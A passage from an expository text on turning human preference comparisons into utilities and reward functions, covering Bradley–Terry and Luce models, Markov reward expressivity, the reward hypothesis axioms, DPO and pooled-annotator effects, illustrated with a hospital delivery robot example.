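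Pooling answers can hide disagreement even when it produces no cycle. Suppose half the nurses always prefer an early, fast run and half always prefer a late, slow one. The pooled answers split evenly, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to this pair gives the two runs equal scores, just as it would if every nurse were indifferent. The designer can easily tell the two cases apart by recording names and repeating some questions, because nurses with firm preferences repeat their answers, while indifferent nurses' answers vary. Separate scores for each group then preserve the disagreement, and the hospital can decide openly how to settle it.

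### The person's own doubt

Designers often use differences in utility to predict how reliably someone will choose the better option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality:

$$
P(c)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big).
$$

Here c is a choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. When β is zero, the choices are random, and as β grows, they approach perfect consistency.

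With β = 1, this model predicts that the manager will choose Run A over the same run with a slow first step 73 per cent of the time, because the two differ by 1 in value. The manager might choose Run A every time, since going fast in the street does no harm, yet agonise over a choice that affects a patient's safety. The model uses a single difference in utility to represent both the stakes of a choice and the manager's certainty, even though the manager can be certain when the stakes are low and doubtful when they are high.

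People may also have no settled view until someone asks. Stuart Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* gives the example of someone who has never thought about liposuction. They might oppose it after hearing that "lazy people can cheat" this way, but favour it after hearing that efficient people can use it to optimise. If they were asked repeatedly with only one of these descriptions, their opinion could look firm. Asking with both would show that it depends on the description.

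### Repair or damage?

Armstrong regards much of this loss as repairing the preferences. He starts from *partial preferences*, which compare situations that differ in only one respect. For example, the judgement that "the same delivery a minute later is worse" puts delivery runs in a chain, and each link can count as one unit of utility. If the links form a cycle, his method treats it as a tie and gives everything in it the same utility.

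He then combines the conflicting values into one reward function. Each value counts according to how strongly the person holds it and how strongly it endorses a particular reward. If the manager holds safety with weight 0.6 and promptness with weight 0.4, and each fully endorses its own reward, the result is

$$
R=0.6\,R_{\text{safety}}+0.4\,R_{\text{promptness}}.
$$

Values about other values can change these weights. If the manager also believes that hurry should count for less near patients, the weight on promptness falls, but never below zero, which would make lateness good in itself. Where the manager has no view yet, Armstrong uses the average of the weights they would give after reflection in hypothetical futures where the AI has not manipulated them.

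He argues for completeness mainly on the grounds that an AI has to act, and an incomplete account of someone's values is not enough to guide it. He asks only that the account be adequate, not perfect. It must not lead to disaster as judged by the person's present values, and a strong value must keep a strong influence unless the person's other values clearly oppose it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both the single scale and preferences as the target of alignment. Values may be *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common unit. If so, a weight of 0.6 on safety implies an exchange rate that does not exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a list of preferences leaves out. They would align an AI system with standards suited to its role that the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For instance, patients and staff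 might agree that a delivery robot never hurries past a bed, whatever trade-offs one manager's answers imply.

Armstrong points out that an AI has to act. Critics of a single utility function can reply that rational action doesn't require one. They think designers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent locally but don't fit any one utility function. They suggest storing the gaps in people's preferences with conditional preference networks and with utilities made up of several numbers or of intervals. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

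Armstrong's framework can accommodate someone who objects to trade-offs, because it lets people's values about the method change it. But the result is still one reward function, so the objection can change the rates at which values are traded off without eliminating the trade-offs. Armstrong admits that he has not yet defined which imagined futures count as free from manipulation, and that some people would reject whatever values an AI attributed to them. Averaging can also go wrong when someone is equally likely to end up caring about something completely or not at all, because the AI then pursues it at half strength, which won't suit the person in either case.

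Whether a change is a repair depends largely on what the person says after seeing the conflict. If the manager sees that three answers form a cycle and withdraws one, removing the cycle corrected a mistake. If the manager thinks carefully about safety and delay and still can't say how much delay a gain in safety is worth, any exchange rate in the reward table is the designer's decision. Someone has to make that decision because the robot must go either fast or slow, but the hospital shouldn't record it as the manager's preference.

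### What a reward can lose without affecting decisions

Some of the information in a reward function makes no difference to what the robot should do. Joar Skalse's thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examines when different reward functions are equivalent in this way. In the simplest case, they differ only by a positive constant factor, which makes no difference for utilities either.

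*Potential shaping* is less obvious. The designer gives each place s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step the potential of the next place minus that of the present one:

$$
R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a)+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).
$$

The potential is zero at the end of the job. When the robot adds up its rewards, every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, leaving −Φ(s₁), where s₁ is the starting place. The robot doesn't choose where it starts, so the expected total changes by the same amount for every policy. The new reward depends on the next place as well as the present place and speed, but averaging over the possible next places removes that dependence without changing any policy's expected total.

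Suppose all three places are equally likely at every step, and the potentials are 0 for the street, 1 for the lobby and 3 for the ward. The expected totals over five steps are then:

| Policy | Original reward | Doubled reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast except on the ward | 6.67 | 13.33 | 5.33 |
| Slow everywhere | 3.33 | 6.67 | 2.00 |
| Fast everywhere | −1.67 | −3.33 | −3.00 |

Keeping the whole ranking of policies is a stricter requirement than keeping only the best policy. If the −3 for a fast step on the ward becomes 1, "fast except on the ward" is still the best policy, but "fast everywhere" rises to 5 and overtakes "slow everywhere". If a fault then limits the robot to one speed for the whole job, using the altered table would lead it to choose fast when slow is better.

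The scale of the rewards also matters for some purposes. In the Boltzmann model, doubling the rewards without halving β makes the manager look surer of every choice. Doubling one reward before adding it to another changes the trade-off between them.

Potential shaping can even reverse comparisons between runs, although it doesn't change which policy is best. Under the original reward, a run with four slow steps on the ward and then one slow step in the street earns 8, while Run A earns 7. Under the shaped reward, the first run earns 5 and Run A still earns 7, because the first run starts on the ward and Run A starts in the street.

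## Turning an ordering of trajectories into a utility or a reward

If the designer knows the manager's whole ordering of the runs, with no mistakes, turning this ordering into a reward takes two conversions. The designer first gives each run one or more numbers that reproduce the ordering, then looks for rewards on single steps that add up to those numbers. The first conversion works for any finite set of runs, although the result can take up more space than the list it replaces. The second often fails, even for ordinary preferences.

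### Ranks and where they fail

If the ordering is complete, each run's rank can serve as its utility. The worst of the 7,776 runs gets 0, the next gets 1, and so on, with tied runs sharing a number. This utility is *compatible* with the ordering in Drago and colleagues' sense, meaning that one run's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the manager considers the first run at least as good.

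The designer can also assign numbers to an infinite list of runs, as long as they can go through it one run at a time. Each new run gets a fraction between the numbers of its neighbours in the ordering, since there is always another fraction between any two.

When outcomes vary continuously, however, an ordering may have no utility. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. Suppose risk to patients and delay can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the manager puts safety strictly first, so delay matters only between runs with exactly the same risk. If a utility for these preferences existed, then at each level of risk the run with no delay would score higher than the run with the longest delay, leaving a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different levels of risk could not overlap, because every run at the safer level would outscore every run at the riskier one. Each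 gap would contain a fraction, so every level of risk would have its own fraction. But there are more values between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such utility exists.

A computer rounds both measurements, which makes the set finite again, but the resulting utility depends on the rounding. With 1,000 levels of each measurement, one level of risk must outweigh 999 levels of delay, and a finer clock would require new weights.

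### Several numbers for each run

A single number per run can't represent incomparable runs, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Drago and colleagues therefore give each run a list of numbers. One run is at least as good as another exactly when none of its numbers is lower than the corresponding number for the other run. Two runs are incomparable when each has a higher number than the other somewhere in the list.

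They prove that such lists always exist and that their minimum length is the *order dimension*, which is the smallest number of complete rankings that all agree on exactly the pairs the original ordering ranks.

Their example has seven trajectories. τ₂ and τ₄ are better than τ₁, τ₇ is better than τ₃, τ₅ is better than both τ₄ and τ₇, and τ₆ is better than both τ₂ and τ₅. These judgements, and those that follow from them by transitivity, settle 13 of the 21 pairs and leave the other eight incomparable.

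To find suitable rankings, Drago and colleagues cover the trajectories with as few *chains* as possible, where a chain is a series in which each trajectory is better than the last. Three are needed here: τ₁–τ₂–τ₆, τ₃–τ₇–τ₅, and τ₄ alone. For each chain, they then build a complete ranking that puts every member of the chain above all the trajectories it is incomparable with. From worst to best, the three rankings are:

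- τ₃, τ₇, τ₁, τ₄, τ₅, τ₂, τ₆
- τ₁, τ₂, τ₄, τ₃, τ₇, τ₅, τ₆
- τ₁, τ₂, τ₃, τ₇, τ₄, τ₅, τ₆

A trajectory's numbers are its positions in the rankings. The method works because, when two trajectories are incomparable, each ranks above the other in the ranking for its own chain.

The third ranking is unnecessary. In the first two, τ₂ has positions 6 and 2 and τ₅ has positions 5 and 6, so they are incomparable. τ₄ has positions 4 and 3, so it is worse than τ₅ in both. These two rankings also represent the other pairs correctly, so the order dimension is two.

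The method can be off by much more than this. The number of chains it needs equals the *width*, the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable runs. For example, the three speed rules from the conditional preference network only compare runs through the same places. For each of the 243 sequences of places, the ten runs with the better speed at exactly two steps are mutually incomparable. The width is therefore 2,430, and the method gives each run 2,430 numbers. Stored as ranks, the numbers for all the runs take up about 31 megabytes, four times as much as the full list with two bits per answer.

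Yet five numbers per run are enough to represent the ordering, one for the run's position in each of five rankings. Every ranking keeps runs through the same places together in a group. Within each group, each ranking gives priority to the speed at a different step. Two of the rankings put the groups in opposite orders, which makes runs through different places incomparable.

A designer who knows where an ordering came from can often find a short list like this. Finding the shortest list for an arbitrary ordering is NP-hard, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee a list reasonably close to the shortest. A utility that preserves the gaps always exists for a finite set of runs, but it may not save any space.

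### A preference that no sum of step rewards can express

The second conversion is harder because a reward has to value each step separately. In the earlier example of the cleaning mat in the lobby, if the robot is going to the ward at step two, the manager wants it to spend step one in the lobby rather than the street, so that it arrives clean. If it is going to the lobby at step two, the manager prefers it to spend step one in the street, because the mat will clean it anyway and a second step in the lobby would only get in visitors' way.

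Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards at steps one and two, and suppose the runs have the same speeds throughout and the same places from step three on. Any sum of step rewards must then satisfy

$$
r_1(\text{lobby})+r_2(\text{ward})>r_1(\text{street})+r_2(\text{ward}),
$$

$$
r_1(\text{street})+r_2(\text{lobby})>r_1(\text{lobby})+r_2(\text{lobby}).
$$

The reward for step two cancels in both lines, so the first line requires r₁(lobby) to be higher than r₁(street) and the second requires it to be lower. No reward function can satisfy both, even if the reward may change from step to step.

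Sums of step rewards can reproduce only eight of the 24 ways to rank the four combinations without ties.

One extra bit of memory solves the problem. The robot starts dirty, a step in the lobby makes it clean, a step in the street makes it dirty again, and a step on the ward changes nothing. If the reward may depend on whether the robot is clean at the start of the step, the table has twelve numbers:

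| Place | Dirty, slow | Dirty, fast | Clean, slow | Clean, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lobby | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ward | −2 | −7 | 2 | −3 |

At slow speed, the table now assigns 2 to lobby then ward, 0 to street then lobby, −1 to lobby then lobby, and −2 to street then ward. Both of the manager's preferences hold. The table also ranks Run A above Run C, by 6 to 2, which was impossible with the original six numbers.

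The earlier sum over pairs of successive steps could also handle these preferences, but it couldn't penalize every further step that a dirty robot spends on the ward. The bit makes this possible because it lasts until the robot leaves for the street or the lobby.

Each additional bit of memory doubles the size of the table. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if the robot remembers everything, the reward for a step can be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. These increases add up to the utility of the whole run, so the rewards lose no information. But the table needs an entry for every history of one to five steps, for a total of 9,330 numbers, compared with 7,776 for a plain table of utilities.

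### Finding out whether a reward exists

A designer can check for such contradictions by computer. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, or a partial ordering of either policies or trajectories. Alice can only use a reward on single steps, called a *Markov* reward.

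They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever of the four directions that is. A reward that makes both "always north" and "always east" optimal also makes it optimal to go north in some squares and east in others. In their simplest example, Bob must choose different actions in two situations, but either action can go with either situation. The cleaning preferences have the same structure, since the manager's two favourite combinations, lobby then ward and street then lobby, each include the lobby exactly once.

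For trajectories, the check uses *linear programming*, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy linear inequalities. A run's total is a sum of unknown rewards, so each comparison gives one inequality. The program maximises the margin by which the rewards satisfy all the inequalities. If the largest margin is positive, the rewards reproduce the ordering; otherwise, no rewards can. If the ranking of the robot's 7,776 runs is complete and has no ties, it needs only 7,775 inequalities, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking.

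Sets of acceptable policies need an extra step, because there may be far too many unacceptable policies to list. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with the unacceptable ones that differ from one of them in a single situation. This is enough because a series of improvements, each in one situation, can turn any bad policy into an optimal one. At some step, the series must pass from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one, and the algorithm has compared that unacceptable policy with the acceptable ones. If it is worse than they are, so are the policies before it in the series.

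The running time grows polynomially with the size of the task description, so the method is practical only if the description is short. The earlier ranking of all 20-step runs would still be impractical. The rewards must also be allowed to take any value, because the problem becomes NP-hard if Alice has to choose them from a fixed set.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that when the program finds no solution, the failure can reveal that the description of the situation leaves something out. In the hospital example, the missing information would be the state of the robot's wheels.

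To see how common failures are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of which had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, a reward could express some of the sets but not all. Sets of very different policies were harder to express than sets of similar ones. These results show that failures are not confined to contrived cases, but they don't show how often a hospital would run into the problem, because real tasks aren't random.

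Another experiment used a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The researchers chose two very cautious policies as acceptable and had the algorithm design a reward for them. With that reward, a standard learning program quickly found one of the two. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different policies. The comparison favors the designed reward, which was built from the acceptable policies, but it shows that an obvious reward can define a different task from the one the designer has in mind.

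One of their theorems also limits the claim that rewards transfer well. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. The hospital might therefore find one reward that works with the old lift and another that works with the new one, but none that works with both.

### When a reward always suffices

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that one can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. This is the *reward hypothesis*. Instead of looking for further counterexamples, Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which preferences it is true of. They start from preferences over lotteries of histories and prove that a Markov reward represents them if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

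| Axiom | What it requires | A manager who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A verdict on every pair of lotteries, even if it is "equally good" | Can't weigh delay against safety |
| Transitivity | No cycles | Prefers whichever run wins on two of three features |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes which is better | Limits the average number of fast steps on the ward |
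| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Accepts no risk of a death, however small, for the sake of speed |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Wants a clean robot on the ward and a dirty one in the lobby |

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and guarantee a utility for whole histories. The fifth turns this utility into a reward. If t is a step and A and B are lotteries over what follows it, the axiom amounts to

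$$
u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)],
$$

where t·A means "t, then A". The factor γ(t) is a *discount*, which says how much everything after the step counts. The manager can check the axiom without knowing any utilities. When γ(t) is 1, for example, it says that a coin toss between "t, then A" and B is exactly as good as a coin toss between "t, then B" and A. Both include the step t with the same probability, and the manager must not care which future it delays.

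The utility of a history h that begins with the step t is then

$$
u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).
$$

When every γ(t) is 1, this is the plain sum used for the robot. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step, which makes their rewards more flexible than plain sums. Such a reward fits the two cleaning preferences from the contradiction if the ward is worth 4, the lobby −1 and the street 0, and a step in the street halves the value of everything after it. Lobby then ward is then worth 3 and street then ward is worth 2, while street then lobby is worth −0.5 and lobby then lobby is worth −2.

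But with these numbers, a dirty robot would go from the street straight to the ward. If the manager wants a clean robot to go on to the ward and a dirty one to go to the lobby, a discount factor between 0 and 1 can't represent that, because it can shrink the difference between ward and lobby but can't reverse it. The twelve-number table represents these preferences because it distinguishes a clean robot's situation from a dirty robot's.

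The theorem also covers a designer who can see more than the agent. A manager who can see the wheels could send the robot a suitable reward even if the robot had no sensor for dirt. The robot would then get the right reward but might not know enough to plan for it.

Whether the theorem supports the reward hypothesis depends on how reasonable the axioms are. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the axioms as limits on what a designer can ask for, since writing down a reward rules out incomparable options and some kinds of risk aversion.

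Independence rules out some goals that set a limit on an average. Suppose the hospital wants the fastest service possible with an average of at most one fast step on the ward per job. Run B has two such steps, so the hospital prefers Run A. But a coin toss between the two runs averages exactly one fast step and a shorter time than Run A, so the hospital prefers the coin toss to Run A. Independence forbids holding both preferences. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with such limits fall outside their account of rational preferences. One could equally conclude that their account is too narrow, because limits on averages are common in safety rules.

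Other researchers keep the goals but give up the single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) examines rewards with several numbers per step, which can express some tasks that a single number can't. For instance, a minimum of one visit to the lobby and a maximum of one together pick out the manager's two favourite combinations. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead proposes axioms for preferences that may depend on what has already happened.

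### Measuring the loss

If no reward fits the ordering exactly, the designer can look for the closest one. Drago and colleagues choose the utilities and the rewards together. The utilities must keep the manager's order, with 1 for the best run, 0 for the worst, and a gap of at least ε between neighbours. Among all such utilities and all rewards that may change from step to step, their program minimises

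$$
\eta=\sum_{\tau}\Big(u(\tau)-\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2 .
$$

The inner sum adds up the rewards over the H steps of a run. If η*, the smallest possible η, is zero, a reward fits perfectly. Otherwise, for a complete ordering, acting on the reward instead of the utility lowers expected utility by at most 2√η*. With m numbers per run, the bound is 2√(mη*).

With ε = 0.1, one best solution for the four cleaning combinations is:

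| Combination | Utility | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby, then ward | 1.0 | 0.725 |
| Street, then lobby | 0.2 | −0.075 |
| Lobby, then lobby | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Street, then ward | 0.0 | 0.275 |

A robot that starts in the street and follows the rewards goes to the ward, although the manager wants it to go to the lobby. The resulting loss in utility is 0.2. The error η* is 0.3025, so the bound allows a loss of up to 1.1, which is more than the whole range of the utility.

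The bound becomes even looser with more runs, because η adds up the errors of all of them. If the rewards miss each of the robot's 7,776 utilities by 0.01, the bound is 1.76. The bound guarantees that a perfect fit loses nothing, but it may be too loose to be useful for a reward that fits fairly well.

A designer can also ignore the sizes of the errors and check how many comparisons the reward gets right. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* for this purpose. A person ranks some trajectories or lotteries over trajectories, the reward ranks the same ones by expected total, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

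$$
\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.
$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

The twelve-number table scores 1, while the rewards in the last table order four of the six pairs correctly and score 0.33. No sum of step rewards can order more than four correctly, because the manager's preferences conflict about step one and, in the same way, about step two, and each conflict prevents at least one pair from being ordered correctly. A sum can still score higher by tying pairs. A reward given only for a first step in the lobby orders just three pairs correctly but scores 0.41, because it ties two pairs and reverses only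 one.

Including lotteries lets the coefficient detect errors in the gaps between utilities. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives a car 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A lottery with a 90 per cent chance of a safe drive and a 10 per cent chance of a crash is then worth 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches their preferences on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is 0.67.

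Rescaling a reward doesn't change its score. Potential shaping doesn't either, if the two options in each pair have the same chance of starting in each place. The four cleaning combinations don't meet this condition, so shaping could change their score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, who chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water. Participants who saw only the reward functions picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. With the coefficient, they did so 93 per cent of the time and reported less mental effort. However, the "expert" ranking behind the scores came from the task's performance measure, which also determined which agents counted as better. The study therefore shows that people can use an accurate score well, but it doesn't show that a real expert's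 ranking would produce an accurate score.

The ranking covered only 12 trajectories. In this small task, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200, but the choice of trajectories matters because a sample with no steps on the ward would give no information about the −3. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, but in the driving example, the one pair that the reward orders incorrectly determines whether the car takes a one in ten chance of a crash.

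## Fitting a score or a density to a sample of comparisons

Nobody is going to rank all 7,776 runs, so in practice a designer has answers for some pairs and fits a model to them. Some answers may also conflict, because the manager might choose differently on another day. The usual model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each outcome x a score r(x) and treats each answer as the toss of a weighted coin:

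$$
P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.
$$

Here A ≻ B means that the person chooses A over B.

Run D is the same as Run A except that the robot goes slowly in the street at step one. Run E is the same as Run D except that the robot also goes slowly in the lobby at step two. The reward table gives Runs A, D and E values of 7, 6 and 5. The model uses only the differences between scores, so 2, 1 and 0 work just as well. With these scores, the manager chooses A over D 73 per cent of the time, D over E 73 per cent, and A over E 88 per cent.

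Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The odds are therefore 2.72 to 1 for A over D and for D over E, and 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39 to 1 for A over E. The first two probabilities determine the third. This saves space, since 7,776 scores determine the probabilities for all thirty million pairs, but it is a strong assumption. If the manager chose A over E only 75 per cent of the time, no scores could fit all three probabilities. No scores can reproduce a cycle either.

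To find the scores, a program minimises the loss

$$
L(r)=-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\log\sigma\big(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser})\big).
$$

The manager's answer adds 0.13 to the loss if it is A over E, which the model rates as more likely, and 2.13 if it is E over A. Under a model that gives every answer a probability of one half, each answer adds 0.69. A basic training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite answer, so choosing E over A moves the scores about seven times as far as choosing A over E.

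If each run has its own separate score, the data provide no information about a run that nobody has compared. Designers therefore usually calculate the score from features of the run, using the six reward numbers or a neural network. They need to test separately whether the result is right for new kinds of choice.

The difference between two fitted scores is the logarithm of the odds that the manager chooses one outcome over the other. If the manager always makes the same choice between the same two outcomes, larger differences always fit better, so the scores grow without limit. The designer then has to penalise large scores or stop training early, and the size of the differences reflects that decision rather than the manager's answers.

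### The score as the logarithm of a distribution

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, give the same scores another meaning. They assume that a person has an *implicit preference distribution* p\*, which divides a total of 1 among all the outcomes. Faced with two outcomes, the person chooses in proportion to their shares:

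$$
P(A\succ B)=\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(A)+p^*(B)}.
$$

Psychologists call this the *Luce choice rule*. It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with p\* in place of the exponential of the score. The average loss on a pair is smallest when the model's probability equals the person's. If every pair has some chance of being in the data, the best possible scores must therefore satisfy, for every A and B,

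$$
e^{r(A)-r(B)}=\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
r(A)-\log p^*(A)=r(B)-\log p^*(B).
$$

Because this holds for every pair, both sides equal the same constant C, and

$$
r(x)=\log p^*(x)+C.
$$

The trained reward is the logarithm of the implicit preference distribution, up to a constant. For the three runs, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives a distribution of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of these shares are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and adding 2.41 to each gives the original scores of 2, 1 and 0.

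These shares are different from the probabilities of the comparisons. Each share belongs to a single outcome, and the shares of all the outcomes add up to 1. The 73 per cent belongs to a pair of outcomes, and adds up to 100 per cent with the 27 per cent for the opposite answer. The shares also depend on which outcomes are in the set. Adding a fourth run with a score of 2 lowers Run A's share from 0.67 to 0.40, but the manager still chooses Run A over Run D 73 per cent of the time. When outcomes vary continuously, like the temperature of a drink, the distribution becomes a *density*, which gives shares to ranges of values.

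The shares also don't describe what a robot will do, whereas the probabilities of trajectories under a policy do. A designer could build a system that produces outcomes in these proportions. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that a language model already assigns a probability to every text, so it could use its own log-probability as the score and would need no separate reward model. But they also say it isn't obvious that p\* makes a good policy. Here, following p\* would mean choosing Run E on 9 per cent of jobs, which the manager probably wouldn't want.

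To check the theory, they simulated an annotator (a person who labels comparisons) whose density over the numbers from −10 to 10 had a narrow peak at −2.5 and a broader one at 2.5. They drew 32,768 random pairs, generated answers with the Luce rule, and trained a small neural network on them. The density calculated from the network's scores closely matched the original, including both peaks. However, the test used a lot of data for a one-dimensional problem, and the simulated annotator followed the assumed rule exactly.

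### Other choice rules and direct preference optimisation

People may not follow the Luce rule. Dumoulin and colleagues extend their result to any rule of the form

$$
P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\Omega(A)-\Omega(B)\big),\qquad
\Omega(x)=f(x)\log p^*(x)+g(x),\quad f(x)>0.
$$

The function f sets how strongly the shares influence choices, and g adds a bonus or penalty independent of them. The Luce rule is the case f = 1 and g = 0. If the model uses the same f and g as the annotator, perfect training recovers p\* exactly. As before, the fitted Ω can differ from the true one only by a constant. A nonzero constant would make every share too small or every share too large, but the shares must add up to 1, so the constant must be zero.

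Another rule might be needed for text. A language model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so long sentences usually have very low probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues built a simulated annotator from a model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the Luce rule, the annotator preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to those of at least 30 about 97 per cent of the time, although that model almost never wrote short ones. Dividing each log-probability by the sentence's length, so that f(x) is 1 over the length, cut the figure to 5 per cent.

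Comparisons alone cannot show which f and g are correct. For example, if f is 2 instead of 1 for the three runs, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 imply shares of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each distribution, used with its own rule, predicts the same answers to every comparison.

The same ambiguity affects *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a widely used method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model π to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting version π₀. The penalty for moving away has a strength β, and the best solution is

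$$
\pi(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.
$$

DPO solves this equation for the reward, which gives β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) plus a constant, and substitutes that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. The constant cancels, so DPO can train the language model directly on the comparisons. In the notation above, f is β and g is −β log π₀.

What DPO learns depends on how people answer. If they judge only how much a text improves on what the starting model would produce, they follow the same rule as DPO, and training recovers p\*. If they follow the Luce rule, training leads to

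$$
\pi(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,p^*(x)^{1/\beta}.
$$

Suppose a route-planning program at first produces Run E 80 per cent of the time and Runs A and D 10 per cent each. With β = 1 and the comparison probabilities above, DPO changes this to 41 per cent for A, 15 for D and 44 for E. Run E remains the most common, even though a manager who follows the Luce rule likes it least. Dumoulin and colleagues trained models with three values of β on a simulated annotator who followed the Luce rule, and the results matched the formula.

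### Two annotators and lukewarm coffee

Pooling the answers of people who disagree can produce a model that suits none of them. Dumoulin and colleagues give the example of two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot, comparing coffees at different temperatures. One of the two, chosen at random, judges each pair, and nobody records which. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys.

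A small version with five evenly spaced temperatures (freezing, iced, lukewarm, hot and scalding) shows how this happens. Each person's score for a coffee is minus the squared number of steps from their favourite, and each person answers half of the comparisons for every pair. Lukewarm then wins 68 per cent of its comparisons, while iced and hot each win 57 per cent. Lukewarm is nobody's favourite, but it does fairly well with both people, whereas iced does very badly with one and hot with the other. When every pair appears equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores follow the order of these win rates, so lukewarm comes first.

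A single person who likes both iced and hot coffee but dislikes lukewarm coffee would give different answers, and the model could learn both peaks. The error comes from treating two people as one, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

The researchers found the same effect in text. They trained one language model on short sentences of up to 20 tokens, one on long sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and a general model on both and all lengths in between. The general model generated 32,768 pairs of sentences, and simulated annotators based on the other two models compared them, using the rule that corrects for length. When each comparison came from either the short-sentence or the long-sentence annotator, picked at random, the model trained on the answers often produced medium-length sentences, which the short-sentence and long-sentence models rarely did. It produced both short and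 long sentences when the answers came from a single annotator that favored both.

In the coffee experiment, fitting a mixture of two models separated the annotators without a record of who had answered. But the designer had to know there were two groups, and the same method failed on the sentences. Recording the annotators' names, as with the nurses, is much simpler.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁴ possible sequences of 50 tokens, so the 32,768 answers in the sentence experiment can't determine an arbitrary density over them. Dumoulin and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why training works anyway. Natural language may occupy a small part of this space, which the starting model already represents well, or moving a model in the right direction may not require the full density.

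### Recovering the density from the winners

Another approach starts from the outcomes that people chose. If the manager compares each pair of the three runs equally often, the winners are distributed like this:

| Run | Score | Implicit preference distribution | Share of the winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| D | 1 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| E | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The winners are more evenly spread than the preferences, because Run D wins fairly often just by being compared with Run E. *Tempering*, which means raising all the shares to some power and rescaling them to add up to 1, can't correct this, because different pairs of runs need different powers. Run A appears among the winners 1.61 times as often as Run D, and turning this into the correct ratio of 2.72 takes a power of 2.1. Run D appears 2.58 times as often as Run E, and reaching the same correct ratio takes a power of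 only 1.06.

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, work out the exact correction for continuous outcomes. Suppose the pairs are drawn uniformly, and write P(x ≻ x′) for the chance that x wins against x′. The density of the winners p_w depends on the position x only through p(x), so the logarithms of both densities rise most steeply in the same direction. Only the steepness differs:

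$$
\nabla\log p(x)=\tau(x)\,\nabla\log p_w(x),\qquad
\tau(x)=\frac{\int P(x\succ x')\,dx'}{\int P(x\succ x')\,[1-P(x\succ x')]\,dx'} .
$$

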